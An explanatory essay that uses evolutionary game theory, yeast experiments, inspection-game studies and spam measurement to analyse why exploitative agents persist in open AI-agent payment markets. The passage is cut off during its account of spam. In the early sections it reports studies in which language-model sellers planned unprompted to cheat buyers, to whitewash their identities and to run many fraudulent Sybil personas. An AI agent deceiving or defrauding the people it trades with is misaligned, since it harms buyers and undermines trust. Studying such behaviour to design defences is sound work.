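# Stable minorities of exploitative agents and what they mean for open multi-agent AI ecosystems

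## How honest and exploitative agents can coexist in a population

Many populations of animals, traders or computer programs contain members that live by cheating or robbing the rest. Their share can hold steady for a very long time, even where every honest member would be better off without them. Evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that grew out of 1970s research on why animals seldom fight to the death, describes when this happens and when the cheats die out or take over instead. The question has recently become practical for AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that buy, sell, negotiate or otherwise act for someone with little supervision.

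Suppose such an agent needs a weather forecast for one town and finds a seller it has never dealt with, who charges two cents. If both use x402, a payment protocol for software, the agent sends a web request, the seller's server replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment. An intermediary called a facilitator then checks the signature and moves the money. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, notes that no human approves the payment. None of the three x402 payment schemes includes a hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver, according to *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), and in the simplest scheme nobody can reverse the payment afterwards. A seller who sends back an invented forecast therefore keeps the two cents. The buyer needs to know how many sellers will behave this way once the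 market has settled, and what keeps the number at that level.

### Who counts as an exploiter, and what to count

An exploitative agent gains by deceiving or robbing those it deals with. This definition depends on the agent's conduct rather than its owner's wishes, because an honest owner can end up with a dishonest agent. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes tests of language-model sellers in a simulated market where buyers' only protection was a reputation system, a record of past conduct that others consult before dealing with someone. Although nobody told the sellers to cheat, probes of their intentions found that every seller planned to do so at the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt. The probes detected plans to abandon an identity and return under a new one, known as whitewashing, at a rate of 63%, and plans to exploit the delay before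 ratings catch up at a rate of only 16%. Plans to cheat are weaker evidence of exploitation than actual thefts.

An open market is one that anyone may enter without prior approval, usually under a new identity at little cost. Exploitation in such a market is hard to measure because "the amount of fraud" can refer to three different fractions. If 20 of 1,000 sellers cheat on every sale, the exploiter share, the fraction of participants that are exploitative, is 2%. If each honest seller makes 10 sales a day and each cheat makes 50, the cheats account for 1,000 of the day's 10,800 sales, or about 9%. If the cheats keep to ten-cent sales while honest sales average a dollar, buyers lose $100 of the $9,900 they spend, or about 1%.

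The gaps between these fractions are likely to be wide among software agents. Hodge counted 198.9 million x402 payments since May 2025, worth $52.7 million, or about 26 cents each, and observes that such payments are too small to trigger nearly any alarm based on value but numerous enough to trigger nearly every alarm based on count. The totals should be read with caution, because self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers made up about half the value, and only between 0.6% and 7.5% of the rest looked like the work of agents.

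One operator may control many paying and receiving wallets at once, as *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) points out, so counting addresses does not show how many people or firms are taking part. Using many false identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies a version in which a single language-model agent runs many seller identities, with listings that are worded differently but equally fraudulent. If one operator controlled all 20 cheats in the imagined market, the exploiter share would be about 0.1%, but the number of bad sales and the loss to buyers would be the same.

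### The hawk–dove game

A payoff is what a participant earns from an encounter, given what both sides do. Under replicator dynamics, a strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. If a strategy has share x and payoff f, and the population's average payoff is f̄, then x changes at the rate x(f − f̄).

The rule can work through imitation as well as genes. Suppose each player occasionally compares its earnings with those of a randomly chosen player and, if the other earned more, copies that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) credits the economist Karl Schlag with showing that this kind of imitation yields exactly the replicator dynamics. Owners who copy whichever agent configuration made money last month would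 be imitating in roughly this way.

A strategy or mix of strategies is evolutionarily stable if selection restores it after a small disturbance. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) introduced the idea to explain why snakes wrestle without using their fangs. In the best-known illustration, two animals compete for a prize, and each follows one of two strategies. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a dove threatens but retreats if the other attacks. If the prize is worth 2 points and an injury subtracts 10, two hawks that meet each have an even chance of winning the prize or being injured, so each averages (2 − 10)/2 = −4 points.

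| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | −4 | 2 |
| A dove earns | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction p of the population are hawks and encounters are random, a hawk earns −4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 6p on average, and a dove earns 1 − p. These payoffs are equal when p is one fifth. This is a mixed equilibrium, a state in which two or more strategies earn the same, so none displaces the others. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) show in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* that, in general, the share of hawks at equilibrium is the value of the prize divided by the cost of injury, which here is 2/10, or 20%.

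The population returns to its equilibrium mix after a disturbance. Suppose half the hawks vanish and their share drops to about 10%. Hawks now meet mostly doves and earn 1.4, against 0.9 for doves, so hawks multiply. If their share rises to 30%, hawks meet each other so often that they earn only 0.2, against 0.7 for doves, and their numbers fall. A more formal test compares the payoff of a player who mixes in the equilibrium proportions with the average payoff in a population whose share of hawks is p. The equilibrium player's advantage is 5(0.2 − p)², which is positive for every p except the equilibrium share, 0.2.

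At the equilibrium every animal, hawk or dove, earns 0.8, whereas each would earn 1 in a population of only doves. The hawks therefore lower the average payoff by a fifth and earn no more than the doves, yet no dove can gain by changing its behavior. The three measures differ here too. Hawks are 20% of the population and take part in 36% of encounters, while all the waste comes from the 4% of encounters in which two hawks meet.

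Because the hawks' share is the ratio of the prize to the cost of injury, harsher penalties reduce it but don't eliminate it. Doubling the cost to 20 lowers the share to 10%, and doubling it again lowers it to 5%. With a prize of 8 and a cost of 10, hawks settle at 80%, and once the prize exceeds the cost, everyone fights. Exploiters can therefore be the majority in a stable mix. *Risk tolerance and control perception in a game-theoretic bioeconomic model*, which concerns small fisheries, lists coexistence with a majority of cooperators and coexistence with a majority of non-cooperators as separate outcomes.

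Maynard Smith and Parker add that a 20% mix can consist of one permanent hawk for every four permanent doves, or of identical animals that each play hawk one time in five. The average payoffs are the same in both cases. The difference matters in markets because banning bad sellers is sensible when some sellers always cheat and the rest never do, but does little when every seller cheats on one sale in five.

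The mix also depends on the contestants having no visible cue that could settle the contest. If both can see who reached the prize first, "fight if you were first, retreat if you were second" becomes stable, the 20% mix is no longer stable, and fights stop. The opposite convention, under which the latecomer wins, is also stable.

### Takeover, tipping and extinction

Coexistence is one of four possible results, and small changes in payoffs can move a population from one to another. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploiters take over. Suppose two honest agents who meet earn 3 each, two exploiters earn 1 each, and an exploiter who meets an honest agent earns 5 and leaves the victim 0. If exploiters make up a share p of the population, an exploiter earns 5 − 4p on average and an honest agent earns 3 − 3p. The difference, 2 − p, is always positive, so exploiters spread from any starting share above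 zero until no honest agents remain. Everyone then earns 1, whereas everyone in a fully honest population would earn 3. Ng (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, starts from the danger that self-interested agents without constraints drift into defection and the gains from trade collapse. In a simulated market of 18 language-model agents, Ng found that a mediation mechanism prevented this collapse. The most effective of the hostile agents set against the mechanism cut honest agents' earnings by 13.3% but could not make the market collapse.

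The prediction that cheats will take over in a one-off dilemma also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations by Martin Nowak and Robert May in which players on a grid dealt only with their neighbours. When a cheat earned 2.8 from an honest neighbour and honest pairs earned 1.1, honest players disappeared within six generations. When the cheat earned only 1.2, clusters of honest players survived alongside cheats, even though cheating still earned more in every encounter. Honest players can also survive when they meet the same partners repeatedly.

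Other payoffs produce a tipping point, a share of cheats above which exploitation spreads and below which it dies out. Suppose honest traders earn 4 each when they deal with each other, perhaps because good work brings further orders, and 0 when they are cheated. A cheat earns 3 from an honest partner and 2 from another cheat. If p is the share of cheats, honest traders average 4 − 4p and cheats average 3 − p, which are equal when p is one third. Unlike the hawk–dove balance, this one is unstable, because any move away from it tends to grow. At 30% cheats, honest traders earn slightly more and the cheats die out, while at 40% the cheats earn more and take over. A single large clean-up could therefore rid such a market of cheats permanently, provided it brought their share below a third.

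All these cases depend on whether a lone exploiter does better than the honest agents around it, and whether a lone honest agent does better than the exploiters around it.

| A lone exploiter among the honest earns | A lone honest agent among exploiters earns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| less than they do | more than they do | extinction of exploiters |
| more than they do | more than they do | stable mix |
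| less than they do | less than they do | tipping point |
| more than they do | less than they do | takeover by exploiters |

*Density games* gives a formula for the balance point where one exists. If a lone exploiter out-earns honest agents by G, and a lone honest agent out-earns exploiters by H, the exploiters' share at the balance point is G/(G + H). The balance point is stable if G and H are both positive, and a tipping point if both are negative. In the hawk–dove example, G is 1 and H is 4, so the share is again one fifth. In the tipping example, G is −1 and H is −2, so the share is one third.

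Language-model agents do not all fall into one of the four rows. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies replicator dynamics to several types of these agents. It finds that one type dominates in one game, while both a cooperative and a deceptive type produce stable states in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

A serious limit of replicator dynamics is its assumption that only encounters make one type grow faster than another. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, describe a prisoner's dilemma in which defectors eliminate cooperators when both types grow equally fast on their own. If the cooperators instead have a growth rate of 1.5 and the defectors 1, with the payoffs from encounters unchanged, the two coexist. An open market seems quite likely to violate the assumption, because honest agents may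 have customers who would keep them running whatever the cheats do, and new cheats may arrive from outside however badly the last ones fared. A steady share of exploiters is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that encounters in the market resemble a hawk-dove game.

### Three reasons exploiters persist

The hawk–dove mix depends on a rare-exploiter advantage, meaning that exploiters earn the most when they are rare and less as they spread. In a market, this could happen because buyers who seldom meet a cheat stop paying for checks, then start again when cheating becomes common. Removing some exploiters therefore raises the earnings of the rest. In the example above, halving the hawks raised each surviving hawk's earnings from 0.8 to 1.4. The lasting remedy is to make exploitation less profitable, through smaller prizes, larger losses for those caught, or checks cheap enough that buyers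 keep making them when cheating is rare.

Exploiters can also persist where exploitation does not pay at all, so long as new ones keep coming. This is an entry and removal balance, a level set by how fast they arrive and how fast someone removes them. Maynard Smith and Price already had a case of it. Their original simulation had five strategies, including a "Retaliator" that fought only when attacked. Hawks did terribly among Retaliators, averaging −18.1 per contest while Retaliators earned 29.0 from each other, and the paper still expected the losing strategies to remain "at a low frequency by mutation". In an open market, registration does the work of mutation. The arithmetic is simple:

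exploiters present = arrivals per day × average days before removal

If 20 exploitative agents arrive each day and each lasts 10 days on average, 200 are present at any time. At those rates, they make up 2% of a market of 10,000 participants, whether the typical exploiter makes or loses money. Multiplying daily arrivals by average stay gives the number present once arrivals and removals have levelled out. While arrivals are still rising, the number present is lower than this calculation gives.

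Catching exploiters in 5 days instead of 10 reduces the number present from 200 to 100. Halving arrivals, for instance by asking newcomers for a deposit, has the same effect. Removal is less effective when exploiters can return under new names, which is called whitewashing. If half of those removed return at once, 20 returning exploiters join the 20 genuine newcomers each day, and the number present doubles from 200 to 400.

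The remaining reason is that the market's operator tolerates some exploitation. The tolerated level is the amount left when removing more would cost the operator more than it saves, counting both investigators' wages and honest customers turned away by mistake. Harsher penalties and entry deposits don't directly address the operator's choice. That choice changes when detection gets cheaper or more accurate, or when the operator has to bear losses that used to fall on its customers.

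An operator unsure which reason applies could remove every exploiter it can find and watch what happens. If a balance of entry and removal sustains the minority, new exploiters would enter the example market at 20 a day, regardless of what they earned. If exploiters have an advantage when rare, the earnings of the few that escaped should jump before their numbers do. If the purge caught every exploiter and no newcomer or honest agent started cheating, exploiters would not return, because there would be none left to imitate. If the operator had been tolerating them, their numbers should return to the old level when the extra spending on enforcement stops.

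## A yeast experiment and a model of costly checking

### Cheaters in a yeast culture

Biologists can watch cooperators and cheats compete in a flask of baker's yeast. The yeast grows best on two simple sugars, glucose and fructose, but it can live on sucrose (table sugar) if it makes invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into those two. The splitting takes place near the cell wall, and *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* (Allen and Nowak, 2013) reports that the cell that makes the enzyme captures only about 1% of the resulting sugar. The rest drifts away to other cells. Making invertase uses up resources, so a cell that makes none saves those resources and still feeds on the sugar its neighbors release.

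Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden ran the competition in *Snowdrift Game Dynamics and Facultative Cheating in Yeast* (2009). Their cooperators had a working invertase gene and their cheaters lacked it. They mixed the two strains in different proportions, grew the mixtures in sucrose, and repeatedly moved a little of each culture into fresh medium. Cheaters spread when they started out rare, and over a wide range of conditions cooperators did too, so cultures that began with very different mixes converged.

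The cooperators could not make histidine, an amino acid that cells need. When the experimenters reduced the histidine in the medium, the cooperators grew more slowly, which in effect increased the disadvantage of cooperating. The cooperators' equilibrium share fell as this disadvantage grew. It also fell when the experimenters added glucose, because cells that are given glucose gain less from making their own. Limiting histidine is a slightly crude way to vary the disadvantage, because a shortage handicaps cooperators whether or not they are making the enzyme at the time.

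Whether cooperators and cheaters coexist depends on how much growth a little extra sugar adds. If cooperators make up a fraction f of the culture, a cheater gets 0.99f units of sugar, and a cooperator gets the same plus the 0.01 it keeps. Growth rises steeply when sugar is scarce and levels off when it is plentiful, so the extra 0.01 matters most in a culture full of cheaters. If growth were proportional to sugar, the extra 0.01 would add the same amount of growth in every mixture. Cooperators would then take over if making the enzyme reduced their growth by less than that amount, and die out if it reduced their growth by more. If the square root of the sugar stands in for growth, the two types grow equally fast when √(0.99f + 0.01) − √(0.99f) equals the growth lost to making the enzyme.

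| Cost of the enzyme | Share of sugar its maker keeps | Cheaters at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1% | none |
| 0.007 | 1% | 49% |
| 0.010 | 1% | 75% |
| 0.020 | 1% | 94% |
| 0.010 | 2% | none |

These figures are illustrative and don't come from the experiment, but cost changes the mix in the same direction in both. The last row corresponds to a later finding from *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* (2024), that cooperators in a yeast population became more common when they kept more of the sugar they produced.

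Nothing in this mechanism keeps cheaters to a minority, and in the laboratory cultures they could make up most of the cells. Among wild yeast, though, about a tenth of strains make no invertase, according to *The Upside of Slackers* (Meadows, 2010). The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts cells and the other counts strains, but they suggest that the share of cheaters in one environment is a poor guide to the share in another.

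It is also hard to tell from the share of cheaters how much they harm the group. In the square-root example, a culture with 75% cheaters grows half as fast as one with none. Yet MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) found in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* that a mixed yeast population can do better as a group than cooperators alone. Sudden stress revealed harm that was not visible during ordinary growth. In a test described in Technology Networks' *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment*, Alvaro Sanchez and Gore abruptly diluted stable cultures. All the pure cooperator populations survived, but only one of six mixed populations adapted to the fast deterioration.

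The game in the 2009 paper's title comes from a story about two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each can shovel or stay in the car. Getting home is worth b to each driver. Clearing the road costs c, which is less than b, and the drivers split that cost if both shovel. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* gives the payoffs as b − c/2 each if both shovel, b − c for a lone shoveller and b for the driver who stays in the car, and nothing if both shirk. Each driver therefore does best by doing the opposite of the other. This puts the game in the same class as hawk–dove, with a stable mix in which the share of shirkers is c/(2b − c). If getting home is worth 10, a quarter of drivers shirk when clearing the road costs 4, and two thirds shirk when it costs 8.

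Yeast fits this account because a cell surrounded by cheats still does better by making a little sugar than by going without. Ordinary yeast also makes less invertase when glucose is plentiful, so a cell that cooperates among cheats contributes less when its neighbors are cooperators.

### When it pays to check a seller

Yeast cells can't inspect their neighbors before sharing food with them, but a buyer can inspect a seller, though this usually takes time or money. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) bases a theory of honesty on people's ability to read one another. It begins with blushing, which embarrasses someone caught in a lie but helps people who are known to blush, because others can trust them. Cheats would find no partners if anyone could read such signs without spending time or money, but they would do better than honest people and replace them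 if nobody could read the signs at all.

A lasting minority of cheats arises in the intermediate case, where telling honest partners from cheats is possible but takes time or money. When everyone is honest, checking is a waste, so people stop, and any cheat who turns up does very well. As cheats multiply, checking becomes worthwhile again and cheats lose partners. The population therefore cannot stay entirely honest or entirely dishonest.

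An inspection game quantifies this argument. In such a game, one side decides whether to obey a rule and the other decides whether to pay for a check. Here the seller either delivers honestly or cheats, and the buyer either checks the goods before paying or doesn't. An honest sale earns the seller w. Cheating adds g if the buyer doesn't check, but a seller who is caught loses the sale and pays a penalty F. A check costs the buyer c, and being cheated costs L. The table gives the buyer's payoff relative to an honest sale without a check, and assumes that a buyer who catches a cheat can buy the same thing elsewhere.

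| | Buyer checks | Buyer doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is honest | seller w, buyer −c | seller w, buyer 0 |
| Seller cheats | seller −F, buyer −c | seller w + g, buyer −L |

Let q be the fraction of sales in which the seller cheats. Checking costs the buyer c for certain, while not checking costs qL on average. If q is above c/L, buyers gain by checking more, and if it is below, they gain by checking less. Cheating therefore settles where the two costs match:

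q = c/L

Now let p be the fraction of sales that buyers check. A cheat earns w + g when nobody checks and −F otherwise, for an average of (1 − p)(w + g) − pF. An honest seller earns w. The two are equal when

p = g/(w + g + F)

If a check costs a buyer 2 cents and being cheated costs the buyer $1, sellers cheat in 2% of sales. If an honest sale earns the seller $1, cheating adds another $1 and the penalty is $2, buyers check 25% of the time. Raising the penalty to $6 halves the rate of checking to 12.5%, but cheating stays at 2%.

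Each side's behavior depends on the other side's payoffs. A harsher penalty makes cheating less attractive, so buyers check less often, until cheating pays as well as it did before. Slightly more thefts then succeed. With a penalty of $2, sellers cheat successfully in 1.5% of sales (2% of the 75% that buyers don't check), and with a penalty of $6, in 1.75%. Buyers lose 2 cents per purchase in both cases, and the penalty changes only how that loss is split between checks and theft. In the hawk–dove game, by contrast, doubling the loss from injury halved the share of hawks.

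Cheating is much more common in this model when payments are small. The x402 payments that Hodge counted averaged about 26 cents. At that size, if a check costs 2 cents and a cheated buyer loses the whole payment, cheating settles at nearly 8% of sales. For the two-cent weather forecast, a two-cent check can never save the buyer more than it costs, so every seller in the model would cheat without some other restraint. Agents that make very small purchases would therefore need checks that cost a small fraction of a cent or that cover many purchases at once.

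Weak checks allow more cheating, just as expensive ones do. If a check catches only half the cheats, cheating must be twice as common before the check is worth buying, so the 2% becomes 4%. Leaving checks to buyers is also inefficient, because a buyer who checks helps deter sellers from cheating others but considers only the loss that the check might prevent on that one purchase.

### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

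*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes an experiment with 196 people in Leipzig that tests the surprising prediction that penalties don't reduce cheating. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half became inspectors for 30 rounds. In each round, a computer randomly grouped two potential thieves with two inspectors. Each potential thief could take money from the other, gaining 5 points and costing the victim 10. Each inspector was assigned one potential thief and could pay 5 points to check whether that person had stolen, earning 10 points for uncovering a theft.

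The reward corresponds to the buyer's avoided loss, so theft should settle at 50% (5/10) regardless of the penalty. The experimenters set the penalty at 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for another 15, and reversed the order in half the sessions. Inspectors should have inspected 83% of the time (5/6) under the weak penalty and 20% (5/25) under the harsh one.

The participants inspected less when the penalty rose, as the theory predicts, but the drop was far smaller than predicted, and theft fell as well. In *Crime and Punishment*, Rauhut (2006) estimates from the same experiment that the harsh penalty lowered inspection by about 15 percentage points, where theory predicted 63, and theft by about 21 points, where theory predicted no change. Inspectors checked more often under the harsh penalty than they would in equilibrium, which made stealing less worthwhile, so people stole less.

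Rauhut and Junker also simulated the experiment with artificial players who made random mistakes in judging others' behavior or in choosing their own. They concluded that people make both kinds of mistake, and that punishment deters theft only because of these mistakes. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) compared the choices with a learning rule called fictitious play, in which each player expects opponents to keep acting as they have so far, and found that people learn slowly in this game. Fifteen rounds may therefore have been too few for inspectors to discover how much less they could inspect. If so, some of the deterrent effect of a new penalty could fade as buyers get used to it, but the experiment was too short to show whether this happens.

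Raising the reward for a successful inspection tests the other half of the theory. It should reduce theft without changing the amount of inspection, because the reward appears only in the formula for theft. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this with 200 people. Theft fell, as predicted, but inspection rose too. People respond to their own incentives as well as their opponents', whereas the theory assumes they respond only to their opponents'.

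For a market designer, this is fairly good evidence that making checks more worthwhile reduces cheating. The evidence that penalties have no effect is much weaker. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for breaking a rule with bonuses for keeping it in another experiment, and found that fines deterred violations. Standard theory also predicts this for the version of the game they used, and it predicts that bonuses will encourage violations.

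Who collects the penalties and who pays the bonuses can explain the difference from the earlier prediction. In the market example, suppose a buyer who catches a cheat collects the $2 penalty. A successful check is now worth $3 to the buyer instead of $1, and cheating settles at 0.02/3, or about 0.7%. A bonus for honesty has the opposite effect if the buyer has to pay it. If each check that finds an honest seller costs the buyer a further 10 cents, cheating has to reach about 11% before checking is worthwhile. To encourage buyers to check, a market should probably give them the penalties and fund any bonuses from another source.

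Some inspectors don't check less when penalties rise. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, divided 675 people into groups of three, in which one member could take 1,500 points meant for a charity and another chose the probability of detection, from 25% to 85%. Enforcers chose higher probabilities at higher sanctions when a person had chosen the sanction, but detection didn't vary with the sanction when a computer had drawn it at random. Enforcers earned nothing extra for catching someone, so the experiment doesn't directly test the formula for cheating. But it shows that human enforcers have motives, such as a sense of responsibility, that the inspection game leaves out. Software that checks purchases for a buyer might have no such motives and could follow the theory more closely, though none of these experiments tested software.

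### Cycles instead of a steady share

The equilibrium of the inspection game is less stable than that of the hawk–dove game. Hawks and doves belong to one population, so a surplus of hawks immediately lowers hawks' earnings. In the inspection game, buyers and sellers are separate populations, so a surplus of cheats doesn't affect cheats' earnings until buyers react, and the surplus is gone by the time buyers have fully reacted.

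Replicator dynamics, applied to each population separately, show the consequence:

cheating changes at the rate q(1 − q)[g − p(w + g + F)]

checking changes at the rate p(1 − p)[qL − c]

The example market starts with 5% of sellers cheating and buyers checking at their equilibrium rate of 25%. Checking is worthwhile at this level of cheating, so it spreads. With checking above 25%, honest sellers earn more than cheats, so cheating declines. Checking peaks at about 28% when cheating has fallen to 2%, then declines because it is no longer worthwhile. Cheating keeps falling, to about 0.5%, until checking drops below 25%. Cheating then rises again, passing 2% when checking is at its low of about 22%, and returns to 5%. The cycle then repeats, and under these equations it neither shrinks nor grows.

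A single measurement of cheating in such a market could give any figure from 0.5% to 5%. A low reading after a campaign of checks would be especially misleading, because cheating is lowest just as buyers start to give up on checks.

The average over a full cycle is still exactly the equilibrium value. Dividing the second rate by p(1 − p) gives qL − c, which is the rate of change of the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Since p returns to its starting value over a full cycle, these changes must add up to zero, so q must average c/L. The same reasoning gives an average checking rate of g/(w + g + F). The cycles therefore undermine the claim that a market must hold a steady minority of cheats, but they do not change its average level of cheating.

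Other learning rules produce different paths. The swings shrink toward the equilibrium if both sides respond to the whole history of play, as in fictitious play, but they can grow if both sides adjust in large, delayed jumps. Large swings can eliminate cheating, at least for a time, because a real market has a finite number of sellers. In a market with 200 sellers who either always cheat or never do, a low point of 0.5% is a single cheat, and if that seller left, none would remain. Cheating would then return only if a new cheat arrived or an honest seller tried it, but buyers who had stopped checking would be easy victims.

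### Committing to a checking rate

The argument so far assumes that the checker decides each time whether a check is worthwhile. A marketplace operator that handles every sale could instead announce a checking rate in advance and keep to it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership and shows that it applies naturally to inspection.

In the example market, suppose the operator takes over checking and commits to inspecting a random 26% of sales, slightly more than buyers would check on their own. A cheat now earns 0.74 × $2 − 0.26 × $2, or 96 cents on average, while an honest seller earns $1, so every seller who cares about money is honest. The checks cost about half a cent per sale, compared with the 2 cents that buyers lost to checks and fraud combined when they decided for themselves whether to check.

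Harsher penalties become useful again when the operator commits to an inspection rate. Raising the penalty from $2 to $6 lets the operator keep cheating near zero by inspecting 13% of sales, at half the cost. Without commitment, the harsher penalty only led buyers to check less often.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a more general version, building on work by the mathematician Michael Maschler. The inspector commits to exactly the rate that would have prevailed without commitment, and the other side obeys the rule instead of sometimes breaking it. At that rate a seller is indifferent between honesty and cheating, so it might seem that some would still cheat. But if they did, the inspector could raise the rate by a tiny amount and make honesty strictly better, so the only response consistent with the inspector's freedom to do this is full honesty. The proof requires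 the inspector to be better off when sellers are honest. An operator that collected a commission on fraudulent sales and bore none of the losses might not meet this condition.

The threat of inspection also deters violations only while it lasts. In von Stengel's model, an inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and the other side can count them. The other side obeys while visits remain and starts breaking the rule as soon as they run out. Suppose the inspector has one visit to use in ten periods, and the offender wants to commit a single violation and would pay a penalty of twice the reward if caught. Von Stengel's formula gives the offender an expected gain of 75% of the reward. The offender waits for the visit and then breaks the rule, failing only in the 25% of cases where the inspector holds the visit back until the last period. A marketplace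 that announced a monthly inspection budget and visibly used it up by the twentieth would face the same problem. Independent random checks on each sale avoid it, provided the money for them doesn't run out.

Keeping the commitment is harder than announcing it. Once sellers are honest, inspections find nothing, so the operator could save money by stopping them. If sellers suspect that it will, the inspections no longer deter them. Von Stengel's inspector therefore uses a roulette wheel or some other device whose odds the other side can verify. An online marketplace could do something similar by publishing how it selects sales for inspection and letting outsiders audit the draws. Sellers also have to learn the actual inspection rate, and they may not infer it from the penalties. In the experiment by Friehe and colleagues, potential offenders' beliefs about the chance of detection hardly changed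 with the size of the sanction, even where enforcers chose higher detection rates.

Mistaken accusations make inspections harder to sustain. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study inspections that can raise false alarms and find that, under reasonable assumptions, leadership still induces the other side to obey the rules. In the example market, if 5% of inspections wrongly condemn an honest seller, honesty pays slightly less, and the rate needed to deter cheating rises from 25% of sales to just under 26%, so inspecting 26% is still barely enough. But about 1.3% of all sales would then end in a penalty for an honest seller. With cheating close to zero, almost every alarm would be false, and honest sellers would have good reason to demand that the inspections stop.

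Committing to an inspection rate defeats the argument that some cheating must persist because honesty makes people careless, but it works only on sellers who have something to lose. The 26% rate deters a seller who could earn $1 honestly and would have to pay the $2 penalty if caught. Suppose instead that a seller has no real product, so it earns nothing unless it cheats, and that it can avoid the penalty by abandoning its identity when caught. Cheating then earns $2 whenever it escapes inspection and loses nothing otherwise, so it pays at any inspection rate below 100%. If the same seller has to leave a $2 deposit that it forfeits when caught, inspecting just over half of sales deters it. With an $18 deposit, inspecting just over a tenth is enough.

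## Email spam and the botnets that send it

Deposits and penalties do little to deter email spammers, who mostly send from other people's computers. Malicious software takes over a computer and adds it to a botnet, a network of infected machines controlled by one operator. When a mail provider blocks one of those machines, the spammer loses almost nothing and switches to another. Email is also extremely open, since anyone can write to any address without permission. Researchers and security companies have measured the resulting spam for almost two decades.

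### How much email is spam

Most long-run figures come from companies that filter mail. In 2010, the security company Kaspersky analyzed about 1.5 million spam messages a day. Some came from the mail of its clients and partners, and some from traps, addresses that exist only to attract spam. The table gives Kaspersky's averages for six years, including the 2017 figure that Bisson (2018) reports, along with the equivalent number of spam messages per legitimate message.

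| Year | Share of email that is spam | Spam messages per legitimate message |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 82.1% | 4.6 |
| 2009 | 85.2% | 5.8 |
| 2011 | 80.3% | 4.1 |
| 2017 | 56% | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 47.3% | 0.9 |
| 2025 | 45.0% | 0.8 |

Spam's share of email has fallen by about half since the peak Kaspersky recorded in 2009. The number of spam messages per legitimate message has fallen much further, to about a seventh of its peak, though any growth in legitimate email would account for part of that fall. The decline in spam's share may have paused. Kaspersky found an average of about 43.5% for most of 2025 but 49.3% in the last quarter, with a high of 52.9% in November.

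Estimates of spam's share of email are hard to compare across sources. A Symantec analyst put it at 73.3% in February 2009, according to InternetNews' *Report Says Spam Arms Race Escalating*, well below Kaspersky's average for that year. VerKo's *«Почта Mail» заблокировала 5 млрд спам-писем за три месяца* (2026) reports that the Russian email provider Mail blocked 5 billion spam messages in the third quarter of 2026. PlayGround.ru's *Аналитика Почты Mail за 3 квартал 2026* (2026) puts the quarter's total at 38 billion messages and says that spam had fallen by a third in a year. That makes spam about 13% of the total, whereas Kaspersky's average for Russian email in 2025 was 43%. A real change of that size within a year seems unlikely. A provider that refuses connections from known spam machines may never count what they would have sent, which could explain much of the gap.

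People see far less spam than these figures suggest, because filters stop most of it. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) gives results for eleven filtering products, one of which caught 99.994% of the spam in the test and blocked no legitimate mail. At the ratio of spam to legitimate mail in Kaspersky's 2025 figures, a filter that good would let through one spam message for about every 20,000 legitimate ones. Most inboxes probably get more spam than that. The review also describes phishing messages that got past many filters. Such messages try to trick people into revealing passwords or paying. One had no attachment, came through a reputable mailing service, and led to a page that checked the visitor's browser before redirecting it.

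### What 350 million messages earned

For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues took over part of Storm, one of the large botnets of the time, to measure how often spam leads to a sale. Storm's master servers sent orders to proxy machines, which relayed them to the worker machines that sent the spam. Any infected computer that outsiders could reach over the internet became a proxy, so the researchers infected eight machines of their own and kept them isolated. During the experiment, 75,869 workers connected to these machines.

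As orders for a pharmacy campaign passed through these proxies, the researchers replaced the links in the messages with links to a copy of the pharmacy's website. The copy recorded what visitors put in their shopping carts and showed an error message at checkout. Storm would have sent the same messages anyway, so nobody received extra spam. The campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Relative to messages sent |
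|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 1 in 12.4 million |

The 28 shopping carts held goods worth $2,731.88, an average of almost $100 per cart. With so few carts, chance alone could have moved the total by a third in either direction. The researchers also could not confirm that all the shoppers would have paid.

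The visitors probably came mostly from inboxes with weak spam filters. The team had Storm send the same spam to test accounts, and Gmail let about 0.007% of it into the inbox, Yahoo 0.002% and Hotmail none. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, the campaign would have reached about 24,000 inboxes, and 44% of those recipients would have had to click to account for its 10,522 visits. Some people may have clicked on messages in their spam folders, but the researchers also found many small mail domains with no effective filter.

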